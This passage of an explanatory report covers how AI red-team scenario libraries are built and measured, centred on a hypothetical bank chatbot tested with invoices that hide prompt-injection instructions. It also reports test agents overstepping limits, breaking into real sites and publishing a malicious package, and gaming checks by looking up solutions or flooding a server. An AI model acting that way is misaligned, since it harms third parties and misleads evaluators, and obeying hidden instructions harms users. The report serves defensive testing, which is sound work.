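| Health | Scan readers, letter summaries, booking assistants | Criminals | 0 | Data theft through shared office products | Referral letter that asks for urgency |
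| Energy and industry | Forecasting, maintenance, intrusion detectors | States, criminals, political hackers | 0 | Evasion of intrusion detectors | Disguised traffic to the control network |
| Government | Face checks, document assistants | Fraudsters, states | 2 | Instructions hidden in citizens' letters | One face under several names |
| Software development | Coding agents, model hubs, add-ons | Criminals, unknown publishers of malicious files | 5 | Hidden text that steers coding agents | Approved add-on that turns malicious |

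The incident counts cover 8 of the 16 attacks on AI systems. The other 8 have no clear sector because they targeted general services such as Tay, VirusTotal or rented language models. Some assignments are debatable. Clearview AI sells to the police, so its exposure could count as a third government case, and Ray is used well beyond software companies.

Eight incidents are too few to rank the sectors. If each incident were equally likely to hit any of the five sectors, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that at least two sectors had none. The zeros for health and energy could therefore be partly luck, even before accounting for differences in reporting.

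Reporting differs greatly between sectors. Bank supervisors demand tests and publish summaries, and of the 16 ATLAS contributors that Cunningham and Dotter list, five are banks, one is a hospital group and none is an electricity company. Software flaws often leave public traces, such as altered code that anyone can inspect, while a misread scan leaves no trace outside the hospital.

Sorting attacks by sector can also separate targets that attackers treat as one opportunity. Monterrey's water utility appears in accounts of the Mexican campaign as both a government victim and an industrial one. Unit 42, the threat research group of Palo Alto Networks, describes another campaign in Latin America that hit a transport organisation, federal ministries and water utilities. A water company that read only its own sector's reports would miss most of its likely attackers' activity.

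Some differences between sectors would remain even with perfect reporting. Criminals attack face checks at tax offices, benefits agencies and cryptocurrency exchanges because a successful match leads straight to money, which isn't true of a face check at a hospital entrance. An attacker who wants to stop a power station has to cross from the office network into the control network, and most banks have no equivalent step. Sectors also differ in who can supply the input. For example, a patient can send a referral letter but can't submit a change to a power station's software.

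Sectors differ less where they use the same products. Of the invented bank's 19 scenarios, 12 concern its chatbot, document assistant and coding agent, which it could have bought from the same suppliers as a hospital or a ministry. Only the 7 about the face check and the fraud detector are specific to its business. A sector library therefore works best as a common set of scenarios for each product, to which the bank or the hospital adds its own data, harms and the few systems that nobody outside its sector uses. When a supplier changes its assistant, every sector can rerun the same tests and has to rewrite only its own additions.

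## How is a scenario turned into a test that can be run again?

To run a scenario as a test, somebody has to name an exact model, write the document that carries the hidden instruction and decide what counts as success. Incident reports rarely include these details, so testers supply them. Another team can repeat the test only if the first team wrote down what it supplied.

### What an incident report leaves out

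| Part of the test | What a report often gives | How testers fill the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A product name and a month | Use the version their own organisation runs |
| System instructions | Nothing, or fragments that the attacker extracted | Use their own system's instructions |
| Tools and permissions | The tools that the attack used | Copy the permissions of the live system |
| Starting state | Nothing | Begin with an empty memory and fixed, fictitious records |
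| Input | A description, or one wording that no longer works | Write new inputs with the same aim |
| Success condition | The damage | Choose an event that a program can detect |
| Number of trials | At least one success | Work it out from the precision they need |

In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) give a similar list for AI agents and add a full trace of each run. They point out that the same model and prompt can behave differently when the agent's memory or a tool's reply changes.

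Every choice in the last column is an assumption, because the system in the report may have differed on that point. Even a missing detail that looks minor can matter, such as the point at which the agent reads the malicious text. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, ran 460 trials on GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku, varying where the text appeared among the tool results, how it was phrased and how many turns the agent had. Position mattered most, and cleaning only the first tool result would have caught 67 per cent of the successful attacks. If a report says only that an agent read a malicious web page, one team might place the page first and another fifth, and their attack success rates could be very different. Both models are small, so larger ones may react differently.

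The supplier's documentation can help testers reproduce the agent's tools and permissions. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* explains that the agent runs commands in a closed container by default, but owners can let it run them directly on their own computer. HiddenLayer's web page attack could do more damage when commands run directly on the computer, so anyone who reproduces it should record which setup they used.

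The same document shows why testers can't take the success condition for granted. OpenClaw's maintainers don't accept a prompt injection as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a security boundary. Under that rule, an agent that obeys a hidden instruction using permissions it already has may have no reportable vulnerability. A bank would call it a failure if its chatbot did the same thing with customer data.

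The simplest record is a list with one line for each gap, stating what the report omitted, what the testers chose and why. Testers should also check the original report, since a coding mistake in the case study would otherwise end up in the test. If two teams later get different results, they can compare their lists and change one assumption at a time.

### A bank's chatbot that reads invoices

Suppose the bank from the previous section connects its chatbot to customers' accounts and lets customers upload documents. A customer can now upload an invoice and ask whether they have already paid it. In the scenario to test, a fraudster has hidden an instruction in the invoice.

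The testers copy the chatbot into a closed environment, with the same model version, settings and instructions as the live one. They create a fictitious customer with forty transactions, each with a reference number that exists nowhere else. The chatbot has two tools, one to search the logged-in customer's transactions and one to email a copy of an answer. During the test, all email goes to a server that stores messages without delivering them.

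The attacker has no account at the bank and wants the customer's transaction history to make a later scam call sound convincing. He can hide text in a document, but he can't write software, see the chatbot's instructions or read its answers. He gets one attempt per customer, because the customer uploads the invoice once.

The forbidden outcome is that the chatbot emails transaction details to any address except the one the customer registered. After each conversation, a program searches the stored messages for the transactions' reference numbers and checks whether any message containing one went to a different address. The chatbot might describe the transactions without their numbers, so the program also sets aside every other message to an unregistered address for a person to read.

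Baek and colleagues recommend separating three levels of success: the attack changes the model's response, changes what the agent plans or does, or causes a verifiable harmful change in a system. The bank's chatbot might tell the customer that it needs to forward the transactions, try to send an email that a permission rule blocks, or send one that arrives. Only the email that arrives counts towards the attack success rate here, but the blocked attempts are also worth recording because they show that the bank depends entirely on the permission rule.

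The testers write fifty invoices that differ in layout, wording and the position of the hidden text, and use each once, in a new conversation. The specification identifies the invoices by number, and the files stay in a restricted folder so that nobody can reuse them against real customers.

The testers use two controls to check the test itself. The same fifty invoices without the hidden text should trigger no alarms, and a message the testers deliberately send to a wrong address should trigger one. The testers also record whether the chatbot answered the customer's question correctly, because a chatbot that refuses to read any document would pass the security test but be useless.

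If the live chatbot asks for confirmation before it sends an email, the testers have to decide how the simulated customer replies. Users of O'Reilly's OpenClaw add-on evidently agreed to a similar request. The cautious choice is to have the simulated customer agree too and to add that assumption to the list.

### Three successes in fifty trials

Suppose three of the fifty invoices make the chatbot leak transactions. The attack success rate is 6 per cent, but another fifty invoices of the same kind might produce one success or seven. The 95 per cent Wilson interval, a standard method that works well for small counts, gives the range of underlying rates that fit the result:

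limits = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.06, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the limits are about 2 and 16 per cent. Out of 1,000 such invoices, between about 20 and 160 might therefore deceive the chatbot.

The supplier then releases a new version, and none of the fifty invoices works. The underlying success rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chatbot has a (1 − p)⁵⁰ chance of resisting all fifty, and that chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 5.8 per cent. The rule of three approximates this upper 95 per cent bound as roughly 3/n after n trials without a success. Here that gives 6 per cent, which is also the rate measured for the old version.

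The bank therefore can't conclude that the new version is safer. If nothing had changed, each of the three successes would have been equally likely with either version, and all three would occur with the same version about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³). With no successes for the new version, there would have to be at least six for the old one to bring that figure below the usual threshold of 5 per cent (2 × 0.5⁶ is about 3 per cent).

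The bank needs about 300 trials without a success to claim with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate is below 1 per cent. It needs about 750 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 6 to 3 per cent. Rashidi's 460 trials cost less than 36 US cents in total, so the computing may be cheap, although larger models cost more. Writing 750 different invoices takes much longer than running the trials.

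Running five invoices 150 times each would save that work, but the results would cover only those five invoices. An average of 6 per cent can mean that three invoices in fifty always work, or that every invoice works 6 per cent of the time. Resending an invoice gains the attacker nothing in the first case, but in the second, twenty attempts would give about a 71 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.94²⁰).

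In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tried to make an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five malicious tasks. The average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent after 25. With an independent 57 per cent chance on every attempt, practically all the attacks would have worked within 25 attempts, so some must have been much harder than others. The model dates from 2024, and its rates are a poor guide to current models.

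In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated 100 harmful requests many times at different temperatures. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the rates for individual requests became far more varied. A bank that reported only the average would miss this change.

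Chouldechova and colleagues argue that attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and the test measures those quantities accurately. They liken breaking the first condition to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. The bank would make the same mistake if it gave the old version one attempt per invoice and the new version ten, or changed its definition of a leak between the two tests. It should run both versions on the same invoices, with the same tools and the same check.

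### Exercises, live attacks and scripts

The invoice test is one of several ways to use the scenario. The main formats compare roughly as follows:

| Format | Cost | Realism | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion exercise | Hours of many people's time | Real decision-makers, imaginary system | Low |
| Threat-led test on live systems | Highest, with specialists at work for months | Highest | Low |
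| Emulation plan | Skilled work to write, little to rerun | Depends on how closely the copy matches the live system | High |
| Automated benchmark | High to build, low per trial | Low for any particular organisation | Highest, while the models remain available |

On 13 June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first discussion exercise, or tabletop, with private companies on AI security incidents. According to WaterISAC's *AI Preparedness/Resilience* (2024), more than 50 experts spent four hours on a simulated incident involving an AI-enabled system, a total of over 200 hours excluding preparation. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the aims, mainly sharing information and improving incident response plans. A second exercise tested a draft playbook with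 AI companies and critical infrastructure operators.

A tabletop exercise could show the bank that nobody on the night shift has the authority to switch off the chatbot, but not whether the chatbot obeys a hidden instruction, because nobody attacks it during the exercise. The exercise is also hard to repeat, since participants who already know the scenario will respond differently.

In a threat-led test, such as those DORA requires of selected European banks, specialists attack live systems. The malicious invoice would face the bank's real filters, monitoring and staff, including any defences the testers forgot to copy into their closed environment. But the specialists improvise, and the bank may have replaced half of its systems before the next test, up to three years later. If the attack then fails, it is hard to tell which change stopped it. ADMIN Magazine describes manual emulation in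 general as expensive, time-consuming and difficult to repeat.

Emulation plans avoid much of this because testers write the steps down once and software carries them out. MITRE's free tool Caldera stores individual attack steps, called "abilities", and combines them into sequences that a tester can run again after every change to the defences. The chatbot scripts that Cunningham and Dotter describe are playbooks for Ansible, a program that sets up computers from written instructions.

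In their May 2026 account, the public release of this code and its connection to Caldera are still planned, with no date for either, and the work is due to continue in the project's 2026 phase. An earlier Caldera plug-in for AI systems, Arsenal, dates from March 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. As of the index's May 2024 check, nobody had changed Arsenal's code since August 2023. Attacks on AI change quickly, so the bank should ask who will maintain any plug-in before building its tests on it.

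### An automated benchmark

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for indirect prompt injection against agents that work through a command line. It combines 40 ordinary tasks, such as fixing a program or organising files, with 56 attacks designed to steal data, alter it, gain higher permissions, weaken a system's protections or install malicious software. A program plants the attack text where the agent is likely to find it during the task, for example in a file's contents or name. Each run takes place in a fresh container with restricted internet access and a limit on turns and cost. The agents also do the tasks without any attack, to show how the attacks affect their normal work.

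Two methods score each run. Fixed checks search for traces such as altered login credentials or a request to the attacker's address. GPT-4o-mini classifies the record of the run by whether the planted text influenced the agent's actions or decisions. In 26,220 runs without defences, the average attack success rate across 19 models was 19.6 per cent as scored by GPT-4o-mini and 15.4 per cent as scored by the fixed checks. These averages mix old and recent models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4.

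Scores for individual models need careful interpretation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate when GPT-4o-mini judged the runs, at 3.2 per cent, but its rate was 11.4 per cent under the fixed checks. Its runs also hit the cost limit and stopped early, and Nguyen and colleagues warn against reading the low rate as robustness. GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3 per cent of attacked runs, yet the attack succeeded in 26.3 per cent, often because the model treated the planted instruction as a necessary part of the job. A bank that checked only whether customers got the right answer would miss such failures.

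Results also depend on the software around the model. The main figures come from tests in Mini-SWE-Agent, a simple program that lets a model run one command at a time. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 combinations of model, task and attack that had succeeded there and repeated them in two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 (22 per cent) worked again. Part of the drop may be luck, because an attack that worked once can fail when repeated, even in the same software. Some models also had small samples. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 25 attacks carried over (Wilson interval 14 to 48 per cent). Still, the bank would be unwise to rely on its model's benchmark score instead of running its own test.

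The benchmark is more useful for comparing defences under equal conditions. On a subset of tasks chosen because agents were especially vulnerable, adding explicit warnings about injected instructions cut the average attack success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent. The warnings also affected performance on normal tasks: Gemma-3-12B completed 16.9 percentage points fewer, while GPT-4o-mini completed more.

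Success rates from competitions between human attackers can't be compared directly with those from a fixed collection of texts such as INFUSE. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent, well below the average in INFUSE, but this doesn't show that people are worse attackers. The competition counted every failed experiment as an attempt, and a success had to include both a harmful action and its concealment, while in INFUSE an attack can count as a success as soon as it influences a decision. The two also tested different models.

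### Why a second run can give a different answer

Suppliers withdraw old models. Claude 3 Haiku became unavailable before Nguyen and colleagues could run it without attacks, so INFUSE has no figure for that model's normal performance. The bank should record the exact version identifier and test the old and new versions side by side while both are available. It can also keep a copy of an open model and include it in every round, because a shift in that unchanged model's results would mean that something in the test has changed.

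Because the chatbot's answers vary randomly, the test needs repeated trials and an interval around the result, as in the invoice test. Setting the temperature to zero makes answers more consistent, but if the live chatbot runs at a higher temperature, the bank would be testing different settings from the ones its customers use.

Web pages and tools change too. An agent that reads a live page in March may find a different page in June, and an updated email tool may start to reject unknown recipients. Baek and colleagues recommend saving snapshots of the environment and replaying them. The bank would store its own copies of pages and tool replies, fix the software versions and reset the chatbot's memory before each conversation. Because the live system keeps changing, the testers need to update the stored copy occasionally. They should then run the same chatbot on the old and new copies to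 measure how much the update alone changes the result.

Scores from before and after a test is repaired also aren't directly comparable unless somebody reruns an old model on the repaired version. CAISI's staff, for example, fixed several bugs in AgentDojo, the public set of agent tests they used for the five malicious tasks, and added new attacks.

Errors by automatic graders are the hardest obstacle to notice, because a wrong score looks just like a right one. Nguyen and colleagues asked people to label a sample of 211 runs without seeing the automatic scores. They found 60 successful attacks, of which the automatic grader, GPT-4o-mini, missed 24. It also wrongly counted 13 of the other 151 runs as successful attacks. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rates are probably lower elsewhere.

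But if the same error rates applied to a chatbot with a true attack success rate of 6 per cent, the grader would report about 36 real successes and 81 false ones in 1,000 trials. The measured rate would be about 11.7 per cent, nearly double the true rate, even though the grader would miss 40 per cent of the real successes. A majority vote among three models from different companies agreed with people much better than GPT-4o-mini alone, with a kappa of 0.92 against 0.53.

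Fixed checks can also fail. CAISI found examples in a test of models' hacking skills, in which a program checked whether a target server had stopped responding. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular software flaw, but it passed by overwhelming the server with endless random data. CAISI's staff found such cases by having a language model search the transcripts and then checking the results themselves. For the invoice test, people could read every recorded success to find false alarms, and a random sample of the failures to find missed leaks.

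### Isolation belongs in the specification

In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task required. The testers had provided internet access so that the agents would have tools like a real attacker's. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute has since tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests and their environments, and that it can now resume most of its evaluations.

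Other cases came from faulty set-ups. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, describes a test that the security company Irregular ran for OpenAI. The instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access. The target's fictional name happened to match a real web address, and the model broke into the real site, treating it as part of the exercise. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model published a malicious package on a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

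Three cases in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so a team could run thousands of tests without seeing the problem. The affected organisations may not notice it either. Two of those Anthropic reached had detected nothing until it told them.

These agents were told to attack something. The bank's chatbot only reads invoices, but hidden text in the invoices tells it to send data to a stranger, and a successful trial would send that data if the test server delivered email. The specification should therefore state how the testers block outside traffic, and they should confirm the block before each round by trying to reach an outside address. Telling the model that it is offline is not enough. Invented email addresses should use endings reserved for testing, such as ".test", which can't belong to anyone. The login details in the copy should not work on any live system.

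A container alone may not be enough for more capable agents, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. Tests with such agents also need live monitoring and a person who can stop the run. The bank's chatbot can only search transactions and send email, so blocking the network and storing the messages should be enough, as long as the testers reconsider these measures whenever the chatbot gains a new tool.

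Isolation also protects the results. When CAISI's staff let models use the internet during hacking challenges, GPT-5 and o3 sometimes looked up published solutions and submitted the answers. In a later run, the same model might find different pages, or none, and get a different score.

SC Media's commentary argues that evaluators should record the configuration of every test, so that if they discover a fault months later, they can tell which customers' runs it affected. The bank's record would contain the model version, the network rules, the tool versions, the list of assumptions and the result of the outside-address check. If somebody later finds that the mail server delivered messages for one week in May, the bank can work out which trials to discard and whether any messages reached a real person.

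## How well do tests built from past attacks predict new ones?

The invoice test can show the bank whether its chatbot resists the fifty invoices its testers wrote. But the bank also wants to know whether the chatbot will resist the next fraudster, who hasn't seen those invoices and may not use an invoice at all.

### The case for starting with past attacks

Attackers tend to reuse methods that worked before. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that American authorities link to the Chinese state, has broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. CISA and its partner agencies (2024) report that the group tailors its methods to each victim but typically follows the same pattern. The group may seem more consistent than it is, because investigators recognise a group partly by its habits and may blame an unusual break-in on somebody else.

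Many organisations are also badly prepared for known attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, companies' log-monitoring systems have detection rules for an average of 21 per cent of the techniques in ATT&CK, and for only 4 of the 10 that attackers use most. The figures come from a security vendor, which has an interest in finding gaps. If they are roughly right, most companies would gain more from testing against known attacks than from imagining new ones.

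Evidence from past attacks also helps testers decide which scenarios to test first. The bank in the earlier example began with 60 combinations of application, attacker and harm, and anyone could invent more. The Shanghai tax fraud gives the bank a reason to start with fake selfie videos, and a colleague who disagrees can argue about that case instead of relying on a hunch. A bank and a hospital that use the same assistant can also compare results if they share scenarios and use the same set-up.

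The ATLAS case studies allow a rough check of how well past attacks predict new ones. If a team had divided 100 tests among AI applications in proportion to the 39 cases dated up to the end of 2024, detectors and face checks would have received about 33 tests, and agents with tools about 3. Of the 29 cases since then, 12 concerned agents and only one concerned a detector or a face check. The earlier cases therefore predicted later targets poorly, although part of the shift reflects what researchers chose to study.

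Past attacks were a better guide to methods. Three of the four OpenClaw demonstrations in 2026 used prompt injection, which a visitor had used against the MathGPT website years earlier. A team that had tested OpenClaw for prompt injection would have tested roughly the right thing.

### One technique, eight ways to carry it out

Security teams often show their coverage of ATT&CK on a heatmap, a copy of the matrix with a technique coloured green once they have a detection rule for it. Feffer (2026) argues in *Beyond the Heatmap* that two organisations can both mark a technique green yet differ greatly in their ability to detect it. An intruder who wants a Windows computer to run a program at a set time can use the scripting tool PowerShell, edit the system's Registry directly, call the program schtasks.exe, or supply a task definition in a file. A rule that looks only for schtasks.exe would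 miss the direct Registry edit.

Feffer calls each of these an implementation, meaning a behaviourally distinct way of carrying out a technique. If a technique has eight known implementations and an organisation's rules detect two, implementation coverage is 2/8, even though the heatmap shows the technique in green.

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense applied this idea to Volt Typhoon's behaviour on Windows. It found that high coverage of the group's techniques can hide gaps in coverage of the different ways to carry out each technique, and weaknesses in the rules themselves. Volt Typhoon is a demanding example because it avoids custom tools, so a rule that searches for a known malicious program may have nothing to find. The centre reached a similar conclusion about ATT&CK labels in general from its study of 144 public detection rules.

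A heatmap can overstate how well a defender detects attacks. Suppose an attack has five steps, each using a different technique with eight implementations, and the defender's rules detect two of the eight at every step. The heatmap shows 100 per cent coverage, but the rules detect only 10 of the 40 implementations, or 25 per cent. An attacker who picks implementations at random would have about a 24 per cent chance (0.75⁵) of completing all five steps undetected.

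The defender would therefore notice at least one step in 76 per cent of attacks, much better than 25 per cent coverage suggests. Help Net Security reports that an average of 13 per cent of rules never fire because of faults such as missing log fields. At that rate, the figure falls to about 71 per cent. Both figures assume that the attacker doesn't know which implementations the rules detect. An attacker who does know can avoid those implementations at every step and remain undetected.

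These studies concern conventional computers, but a test of an AI system can fail in the same way. Suppose none of the bank's fifty invoices with hidden text deceives the new version of its chatbot. Fraudsters could also put the instruction in the file name or in a picture of a company stamp. If 40 per cent of them use hidden text, which never works, and the rest use methods that work 20 per cent of the time, the overall success rate is 12 per cent (0.6 × 0.2). The bank's upper bound of 6 per cent, calculated from its fifty trials, applies only to hidden text. Running thousands more of the same trials would lower that bound but not the overall success rate.

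The best reply is that this is a reason to have several tests per technique, not to stop using past attacks. SpecterOps' *Why a Single Test Case is Insufficient* (2024) suggests checking a detection rule against two tools that do the same thing. If the rule catches only one, it depends on details of that tool and not on the behaviour they share. The bank could apply this by giving its chatbot the same instruction as hidden text, as a file name and as a picture. If the defence blocks only the hidden text, it probably recognises hidden text and not the attempted theft.

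The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has built a catalogue of ways to implement ATT&CK techniques. Its staff combined the examples in ATT&CK with Atomic Red Team, a public collection of small attack tests, and used a language model to break this material into steps. The catalogue shows gaps in test coverage, but it includes only known methods. If a technique with eight known implementations actually has twelve, a team that tests two of them covers 17 per cent (2/12), not 25 per cent (2/8). The catalogue is also limited to ATT&CK, so a team that tests a chatbot has to draw up its own list.

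### What researchers have tested on AI agents

Tests can omit whole classes of attack, as well as ways of carrying out a known one. In a September 2026 survey of 66 studies of AI agent security, Baek and colleagues compared the threats researchers have described with those they have tested. They looked closely at 11 benchmarks and at 22 studies that ran real attacks and published at least some of their material.

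Most of the 22 studies concern prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoned memory, or attacks through an agent's tools. Far fewer examine attacks that persist from one session to the next, weaknesses in human oversight, or failures in the infrastructure and rules around the agents. Sixteen tested a single agent, and six tested several agents working together. Ten of the 11 benchmarks also use single agents. One of those ten benchmarks contains 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, so a large number of trials doesn't guarantee variety in the systems tested.

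If the bank's chatbot hands payment queries to a second agent, the bank will therefore learn little from most of these benchmarks about the connection between the two. Results from one arrangement of agents may not apply to another either. In one study, agents that passed messages along a chain were especially vulnerable to an attacker who altered them. In another, chains were among the arrangements that leaked the least private data. Baek and colleagues don't treat these results as contradictory, because the attackers had different powers and the researchers measured different harms.

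Some of the gaps match attacks that have already happened. Baek and colleagues found little systematic testing of whether a tool remains safe after installation, yet the Postmark add-on turned malicious in an update, in one of the few real incidents in ATLAS that affected agents' users. Baek and colleagues also ask when human approval reduces risk and when tired or poorly informed people become another weakness, as may have happened with O'Reilly's poisoned add-on.

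The survey covers a selection of studies and leaves out experiments without public material, which presumably include much of what companies do privately. Ten of the benchmarks come from the same 22 studies, so the two sets of figures largely describe the same work.

### How long does a known attack keep working?

The exact wording of an attack can become useless within days. Anthropic, for example, fixed the Claude Code flaw six days after Microsoft reported it. A supplier that runs a model as an online service can repair it for every customer at once.

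Flaws in software that customers maintain themselves can last much longer. According to MITRE's *Security Tech That Can Make a Difference During an Attack*, Volt Typhoon entered the network of an electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, through a year-old firewall flaw and stayed undetected for more than 300 days. Attackers were still using the Ray flaw two years after the first campaign. An AI system usually contains both kinds of component, so one library entry may combine a prompt that no longer works with a server flaw that will remain usable for years.

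These cases don't show the average lifetime, because people tend to write about flaws that were repaired unusually fast or neglected unusually long. A team could measure lifetimes by running the same attacks against every new version of a model and recording when each attack stops working. Baek and colleagues recommend test collections that keep old tasks, settings and results for this sort of comparison. But they list as an open question how to keep results comparable while models, tools and environments change.

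There is even less evidence on whether an attack that one model resists will work again on its successor. It may, because training a new model could weaken a defence that nobody checks. But an old method can return in a new product. The kind of poisoning that ruined Tay came back when ChatGPT gained a memory and a researcher planted false facts in it.

It makes sense to keep old attacks but count them separately from current ones. Suppose a library contains 20 attacks that each work 30 per cent of the time and 80 that no longer work at all. The average success rate is 6 per cent, which looks reassuring only because it includes the 80 that no longer work. A team that never removes such attacks from the average could report steady improvement for years without making its system safer.

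Testers could archive an attack after it fails on three successive versions of a model, as long as they run enough trials on each version. Ten trials per version are too few, because an attack that still works 5 per cent of the time has about a 21 per cent chance of failing all 30 (0.95³⁰). With fifty per version, the chance that it fails every time is less than 1 in 2,000. Rerunning the archive on each new model takes little work, since the inputs already exist, and any attack that succeeds should return to the main set.

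The team should retire an entry completely only when the function it targets no longer exists, and reconsider it if a similar function comes back. ATLAS would make this easier if it recorded the last version on which each attack worked and the first on which it failed. Its case studies give the date of the attack but have no field for either version.

### When attackers adjust to the defence

A supplier can tune its model to resist the attacks in a library, but attackers will then try something else. CAISI's staff reported in 2025 that the strongest known attack on an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest of their new attacks 81 per cent.

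Testers can allow for this by varying their scenarios and keeping some secret. Suppose the bank writes 600 invoices and gives a random half to its supplier. Before the supplier repairs the chatbot, 12 per cent of the invoices in each half succeed. Afterwards, 2 per cent of the shared invoices succeed, and 11 per cent of the secret ones. The supplier could truthfully report a fall of 10 percentage points, but the success rate fell by only 1 point on the invoices it hadn't seen. The split needs to be random because otherwise the secret invoices might have been harder to block.

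Because the same people wrote both halves, the secret half may not show whether the repair works against a different method. To test that, the bank should hold back every invoice that uses a particular method. For example, it could share the invoices with hidden text and keep the ones that put the instruction in a picture. It also has to replace the secret invoices regularly, because a supplier that runs the model may keep a record of every document the bank sends.

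Defences that are hard to get around also help. Feffer uses "robustness" for how difficult a signal is for an attacker to evade. File names and other details the attacker controls score poorly, while actions the attacker can hardly avoid score well. For the bank, a filter that searches invoices for the words "ignore your instructions" is easy to defeat with a synonym. A rule that the chatbot may email only the customer's registered address is much harder to defeat, because the stolen data has to leave somehow. But the rule covers only email, and EchoLeak sent data out in requests to a web address, so the bank would have to control that route too.

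Feffer's other measure, precision, is how well a signal separates malicious from harmless activity. The address rule is robust, but it would also stop a customer from sending a statement to an accountant.

Few published studies test attackers who adapt to a defence. Of the 22 studies surveyed by Baek and colleagues, only 7 tested a defence, so at most 7 could have let the attacker respond to one. Baek and colleagues want future tests to let the attacker adapt, and to report the attacker's access and budget. Those details matter because a defence that withstands ten attempts by someone unfamiliar with it may still fail against an attacker who has read its documentation and can try ten thousand times.

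### Who should be able to read the tests?

Attackers can read a public library, and developers can train their models on its tests. A model that has learned to refuse the malicious instructions in fifty published invoices may still follow those in a new one. Models with internet access can also look up the answers, as some did in CAISI's hacking challenges. All 22 studies in the survey released attack prompts or something similar, so much of the material is already public.

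The best argument for full publication is that outsiders can check and repeat the work. For example, anyone who reads the ATLAS file can see that its entry on Amazon Q describes deletions that never took place. Publication also helps small companies that could not write such tests themselves or join a closed group. It does little harm once a supplier has repaired the flaw, but more if nobody knows how to repair it.

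Under tiered access, the maintainers publish the scenario, the set-up and the success condition, but give the exact inputs only to approved testers. This keeps the tests useful for longer and still tells everyone which attacks to worry about. However, someone has to decide which testers qualify, and one careless tester can leak the files. Outsiders also have to trust the results. Maintainers can reduce that problem by publishing a digital fingerprint of the secret files, so they can later prove they haven't changed the tests to suit a particular model.

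Sharing within a sector works like MITRE's confidential reporting channel, but the members face similar attackers and can discuss details that would identify the victim. Such work can also lead to publication, as with MITRE's Fight Fraud Framework. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense says it developed the framework with banks such as JPMorganChase and Lloyds and with the information-sharing bodies for finance, aviation, and retail and hospitality. The framework describes fraudsters' behaviour, not particular people or tools, so it gives defenders a common vocabulary without supplying a ready-made attack.

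The main weakness of sector groups is that attackers don't stay within one sector. Volt Typhoon has entered organisations in at least four. CISA reports that some victims were small organisations with limited security that provide critical services to larger ones. These suppliers are probably the least likely to belong to a closed sector group, but an attacker may reach the group's members through them.

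The best compromise for most libraries is to publish the scenarios and restrict the exact inputs while they still work. A library can release the old inputs once the supplier has fixed the flaw or the testers have written replacements, so that others can check the earlier results. Restricting the inputs wouldn't stop skilled attackers from working out their own from the published scenario, but it would prevent unskilled attackers from copying them.

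### Do libraries reduce harm?

None of the work described so far shows that organisations using attack scenario libraries suffer fewer or smaller incidents. Cunningham and Dotter count what their project added to ATLAS, including more than 20 case studies and more than 10 mitigations. The Volt Typhoon study examines detection rules, and the survey by Baek and colleagues examines experiments. Intel's estimate for its attacker library concerns the time spent on planning.

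The Center for Threat-Informed Defense invites defenders to try its advice on one or two ambiguous techniques, whose traces don't show whether someone meant harm, and to report how their false alarms, workload and missed detections change. These reports would be useful, but teams that saw an improvement may be more willing to send one.

The Littleton case shows why it is hard to credit a scenario library with a good outcome. The utility had gaps in its security policies, but the intruders never reached its industrial equipment because it was on a separate network. A scenario library might have led managers to separate the networks, or an engineer's common sense might have been enough. MITRE's account attributes the outcome to the separation and doesn't mention a library.

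Comparing incidents at organisations with and without a library would need many participants. If 2 per cent of organisations suffer a serious attack on their AI each year and a library halves that rate, a one-year study would need about 2,300 organisations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Better detection by organisations with a library could also hide the benefit. Suppose attackers succeed against 5 per cent of organisations without a library and 2.5 per cent of those with one. If the first group notices 40 per cent of these attacks and the second notices 80 per cent, both would record successful attacks on 2 per cent of organisations.

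A smaller experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could give a library to half of a group of development teams, chosen at random, then have independent testers attack every team's system with methods that aren't in the library. The researchers would know about every attack, and successes would be common enough to count. If the library cut the share of systems that the testers broke into from 40 to 20 per cent, about 80 systems in each half would give the same 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The experiment would measure resistance to new attacks, but not how often criminals attempt them or how much damage those attacks do.
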